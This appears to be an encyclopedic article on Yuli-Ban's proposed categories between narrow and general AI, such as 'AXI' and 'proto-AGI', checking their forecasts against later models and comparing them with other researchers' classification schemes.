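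General function therefore combines abilities that have developed at different speeds. By early 2026, models could correct many of their own errors when they got clear feedback. They did worse when nothing indicated a mistake, or when a job required months of accumulated experience. If these abilities keep arriving separately, there will be no single moment of transition like helium becoming a superfluid.

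Speed raises a similar difficulty for quantitative superintelligence, which Yuli-Ban treats as a form of general AI. Language models already write much faster than people, so a system in the AXI stage could work at superhuman speed in one field without having general function.

### Did proto-AGI arrive on time?

Between 9 and 11 May 2022, just before the release of Gato, Yuli-Ban wrote that proto-AGI was "almost certainly no more than two to five years away", or May 2027 at the latest. Whether the forecast has come true depends on what "proto-AGI" means.

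| Meaning of "proto-AGI" | Where it comes from | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One system that learns many tasks from several kinds of data and applies its knowledge to new tasks | Definition attributed to Yuli-Ban on the forum, August 2021 | Reached by early 2024 |
| Clear generality across many domains | LessWrong comment on Gato | Reached by Gato itself, within days of the forecast |
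| Something like Gato, but larger and stronger | Forum post on Gato, May 2022 | Probably reached, though Yuli-Ban set no threshold |
| Able to do every task in every job without human help | Post of January 2026 | Not reached |

The 2021 definition is the fairest to use because it was current when Yuli-Ban made the forecast. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro met it in February 2024. The model accepted text, images, sound and video, and it learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book and other materials in its prompt. Google found that it translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. By this definition, Yuli-Ban was right, and the system arrived near the early end of the forecast range.

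But Yuli-Ban cannot claim this success while holding to the 2026 definition, which excludes Gemini. Under that stricter definition, the forecast has five months left to come true. In the January post, Yuli-Ban allowed that a system with general function could appear within a year or two, and so had not given up on the original timetable.

### Did people keep calling intermediate models AGI?

In a post from 2017 or 2018, Yuli-Ban also predicted that intermediate models would fill the 2020s and that people would call them AGI every few weeks. The post is lost, so nobody can check its wording or how confident Yuli-Ban was. The closest surviving passage is in the 2020 essay, where Yuli-Ban complains that talk of more general AI made some people think AGI was near.

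The description fits events fairly well. Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for thinking, called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". Google researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris rated large multimodal models as "emerging AGI", according to *AGI Defined*. The economist Tyler Cowen judged o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, to be AGI, according to a comment under *AGI considered harmful*. Around the start of 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball said much the same of Claude Opus 4.5, a claim that Planned Obsolescence rejected. In January the novelist Robin Sloan declared "AGI is here!" in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, made a similar claim in February. "Every few weeks" exaggerates the pace for most of the decade but is about right for that winter.

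Yuli-Ban's prediction implies that these people were mistaken, which is harder to show. Sloan argued that all earlier AI had a particular purpose, whereas language models turned out to be general. Yuli-Ban agrees and calls this general capability. Duraisamy's version of AGI requires uneven expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks, which is close to a definition of artificial expert intelligence. Even Matuschak's term "amnesiac" refers to the same defect that Yuli-Ban gives as a reason for withholding the label. They largely agree with Yuli-Ban about what the models can do, but disagree about how much a model must be able to do to count as "general."

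## How did other people receive and reuse the terms?

None of these writers called the models artificial expert intelligence. Yuli-Ban had written in *The case for artificial expert intelligence* that someone with no influence in data science was unlikely to make a new term take off.

The 2026 post has had little known response, with 15 points and no comments on LessWrong by March of that year. Members' votes carry different weights, so the 15 points may come from only a few readers. Posts often get no comments, so this isn't evidence that people rejected the idea. The subject has attracted more interest elsewhere on the site. The highest-scoring post on its list about narrow AI, with 123 points and 77 comments, summarises Eric Drexler's argument that a collection of specialised AI services could do the work people expect from a general AI.

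No other writer has been found using "AXI" in Yuli-Ban's sense. Some people may have used it on Reddit, where Yuli-Ban posted often and old comments are hard to search. The abbreviation also makes searching harder, because chip designers had already been using it since 2003 for a standard way of connecting the parts of a processor. Yuli-Ban believed that "AXI" was original, and had ruled out "artificial specialized intelligence" and "artificial networked intelligence" because their initials already stood for superintelligence and narrow AI.

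According to an article that Yuli-Ban reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Shane Legg, later DeepMind's chief scientist, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays. The book and a yearly conference that Goertzel launched in 2008 then made the term common, whereas Yuli-Ban had no such means of spreading "AXI".

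### Replies on the Future Timeline forum

Yuli-Ban's older name, "less-narrow AI", may have spread slightly further. In May 2022, after Gato's release, Yuli-Ban wrote in the forum's AGI thread that a member called Funkervogt "said it best" by describing Gato as basically a less-narrow AI. Yuli-Ban didn't quote Funkervogt directly, so the wording may be Yuli-Ban's own. If it is Funkervogt's, this is the only known case of someone else using one of Yuli-Ban's names for the middle category to describe a particular system.

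Another member tried to summarize what Yuli-Ban had written on the forum and Reddit as saying that real AGI, not just proto-AGI, only required changing the model from "feedforward" to "recursive learning" and making it bigger. The member thought making it bigger would be easy and asked how hard the change to recursive learning would be. Yuli-Ban didn't know and suggested asking Starspawn0, who had first pointed out that models like GPT-3 stop learning after training.

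The summary leaves out the middle category. It also confuses a network's lack of loops with its lack of continuous learning. In a feedforward network, information passes from input to output without looping back. Recurrent networks, which do have loops, were common before transformers, but their weights also normally stayed fixed after training. Adding loops therefore doesn't make a network learn continuously. Yuli-Ban, who had also used the vague word "recursivity", explained the lack of continuous learning in a reply but didn't correct the confusion.

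Tadasuke, a regular on the forum, responded to Yuli-Ban's forecast of proto-AGI within two to five years, not to the classification. In the same thread, just before Gato appeared, Tadasuke "now" agreed that proto-AGI was only a few years away, but expected the AI available to the public to be far from the best possible. The word "now" suggests a change of mind, which Tadasuke didn't explain. Tadasuke and Yuli-Ban may also have meant different things by "proto-AGI".

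### "Proto-AGI" and "weak AGI"

"Proto-AGI" was more popular than "AXI". Ozzie guy, who credited Yuli-Ban and Starspawn0 with a definition of it in the 2021 thread on Google Pathways, was unsure what came next. Ozzie guy had assumed it was human-level AGI, but then saw people discuss an AGI that was neither "proto" nor human-level. In a later post, Ozzie guy dropped the prefix and announced that Google was building an AGI that could learn an infinite number of tasks. This kind of misunderstanding had made Yuli-Ban wary of "proto-AGI" in 2020. Yuli-Ban replied more carefully, asking for benchmarks and tests.

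The forum's main AGI thread also lost the "proto-" prefix. Replies in April and May 2022 had the subject line "Proto-AGI/First Generation AGI News and Discussions", but by early May 2023 they had the present title, which mentions only AGI. ChatGPT was released between those dates. It is not known who chose or replaced the first title.

Yuli-Ban didn't insist on "AXI" in the thread either. In spring 2024, Yuli-Ban wrote that a "first-generation AGI" would probably combine a language model, a swarm of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and a way to search by concept. That July, the member Cyber_Rebel compared OpenAI's five-level scale, which runs from conversational AI to AI that can run an organisation, with a scale from Google DeepMind. The large laboratories' schemes had reached the forum within months, but even people who knew Yuli-Ban's work didn't use "AXI" in the discussion.

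It was still missing in late 2025. In the thread, Cyber_Rebel said that the "proto-AGI" that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "references" wouldn't need a body. weatheriscool wanted AGI to learn in real time and control a humanoid robot, with the android Data from *Star Trek* as the model. firestar464 thought that movement should count because AGI is being compared with people. Nothing suggests that Hassabis took the word from Yuli-Ban. "Proto-" is a common prefix for an early version of something, so different people could easily arrive at "proto-AGI" separately.

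Other people also used the term "weak AGI" independently. In April 2022 Yuli-Ban reposted a comment in the forum thread by the Reddit user All-DayErrDay, who defined weak AGI as a system that equals or exceeds people at enough tasks to raise productivity significantly, but still can't fill many important roles. That is closer to AXI than to the "weak general AI" of 2017, which Yuli-Ban had compared to a worm or a mouse. All-DayErrDay gave weak AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2032 and expected AGI itself between 2039 and 2047, but found the gap hard to justify because they couldn't see how weak AGI could exist for more than three to five years without leading to AGI. Yuli-Ban's scheme doesn't resolve this problem, because it doesn't specify how long the middle stage should last.

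The comment was about a forecast on Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. In May 2022 Yuli-Ban reported in the thread that the predicted date for AGI had moved from 2042 to 2029 in a month, and soon added that it had reached 2027. But the question was about "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system had to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all four and still be unable to do most jobs. Yuli-Ban left out "weakly" and so presented a forecast about an intermediate system as one about AGI, which is the confusion that "AXI" was supposed to prevent.

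### Three other proposals

Researchers have also tried to describe the difference between narrow and general AI, with no sign that they borrowed from Yuli-Ban. In 2013 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed that a system is domain-specific if people must redesign it before it can work in another domain. Deep Blue could not learn to sort mail however often someone demonstrated the job, whereas an ordinary person can learn to cook, drive or look after children. Yampolskiy called domain-specific systems "domain expert" AI and thought that they could provide most of the benefits people hope for from AGI. He used "expert" for a narrow system, whereas Yuli-Ban uses it for one that has begun to generalise.

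The test works well for Deep Blue but less well for newer systems, because it depends on what counts as a redesign. MuZero used the same method for every game but needed new training for each one. If new training counts as a redesign, each MuZero network is domain-specific; otherwise, the method can move between games without a redesign. The test is harder still to apply to a language model, because a new instruction is often enough to move the model from contract law to cookery.

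*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind scale that Cyber_Rebel mentioned, rates performance and generality separately. An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system is also rated narrow if it does a defined task or set of tasks, or general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

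This solves one problem with AXI, which is that Yuli-Ban put AlphaZero and GPT-2 in the same category. AlphaZero is superhuman but narrow on this scale. GPT-2 had more breadth and much less skill, and a scheme with two ratings can record both facts. But the scale has only two degrees of generality, so it doesn't fill the gap that first bothered Yuli-Ban. The network that learned 57 Atari games would still be rated narrow, just like a network that learned one.

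The third proposal, the "artificial expert intelligence" of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is also meant to avoid the limits of both narrow and general AI, but through precision. Their method splits a hard problem into smaller steps and controls the error in each, so that the whole argument is probably correct to within a chosen limit. Without such control, even a widely capable system can fail at expert work because small errors add up. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate per step to one in 10,000 raises that to 99%.

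The leading chatbots of late 2026 get a different label under each scheme.

| Scheme | What decides the label | Where a leading chatbot belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Whether it can change domain without a redesign | Not domain-specific within desk work; probably domain-specific if the new job is driving or childcare |
| *Levels of AGI* | Skill across a wide range of non-physical tasks | At least "emerging AGI", arguably "competent AGI" |
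| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Precise reasoning with controlled error | Not expert by itself; closer when a proof checker tests each step |
| Yuli-Ban, 2026 | General function as well as general capability | AXI |

The disagreement is partly about physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* leaves them out, so a chatbot isn't marked down for being unable to handle objects, but Yuli-Ban's 2026 test covers every job. They also disagree about where "AGI" begins. Morris and colleagues apply the word once a system has roughly an unskilled person's ability across a wide range of tasks, and then grade its progress from there. Yuli-Ban applies it only when a system no longer needs human help, so the two could agree on everything a chatbot can do and still use different terms for it.

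The standard set by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is probably the most useful of the four for someone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot, because it concerns how often the answer is wrong. It would be less useful for Yuli-Ban's purpose of forecasting which jobs AI might affect next, where breadth matters more.

### Are humans general?

All these schemes except that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure generality at least partly by what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object that people aren't general either. They think humans are good at tasks that mattered for survival and bad or hopeless at most others, but don't notice because they rarely attempt the others. For example, nobody can look at a protein's chemical sequence and see how it will fold. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important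 they do and can also fill gaps in their abilities.

Research on expertise supports part of this objection. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players chess positions and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the positions came from real games, but lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned thousands of familiar patterns but did not have a better memory in general. The experiment shows that a skill is specialised, but it doesn't show that the ability to acquire skills is specialised too. Someone who has mastered chess can also learn to cook, which is the kind of generality Yampolskiy had in mind.

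Yuli-Ban's 2026 definition partly avoids the objection because it compares a system with the whole range of human jobs and so doesn't assume that any person is general. That range includes jobs people can do only with machines. For example, a biologist who uses software to predict how a protein folds is doing a job, so predicting protein folding counts.

But people created these jobs around human needs and abilities. A system that could do all of them would be general across human work, which Goldfeder and colleagues could still call a specialised range. Yuli-Ban defends the word in *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto-AGI* by saying that the first such systems will be general, "tautologically speaking, because they're general," which doesn't answer the objection. The better reply would be to drop the word "general" and keep the test, since "universal task automation"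 would be just as important under any name.

Another practical disagreement is whether one system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialisation. Yuli-Ban's 2024 proposal is more compatible with this than the later definition might suggest, because it compared the first AGI to a corporation, with the language model as the building and the agents as the staff. The staff included executives, critics and smaller assistants that the larger agents could hire as needed. Yuli-Ban based the idea partly on figures from the AI researcher Andrew Ng in the forum thread. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on a coding test in one go, but up to 95.1% in a loop that let it revise its answers. The newer GPT-4 scored 67.0% in one go.

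A corporation can do far more kinds of work than any of its employees, so a group of specialists might pass Yuli-Ban's test even if none of them is general. But the case for AXI grew out of dissatisfaction with the idea that a program with several abilities is only a bundle of narrow ones. If a well-coordinated bundle can count as AGI, AI could reach AGI without any single model becoming much more general.
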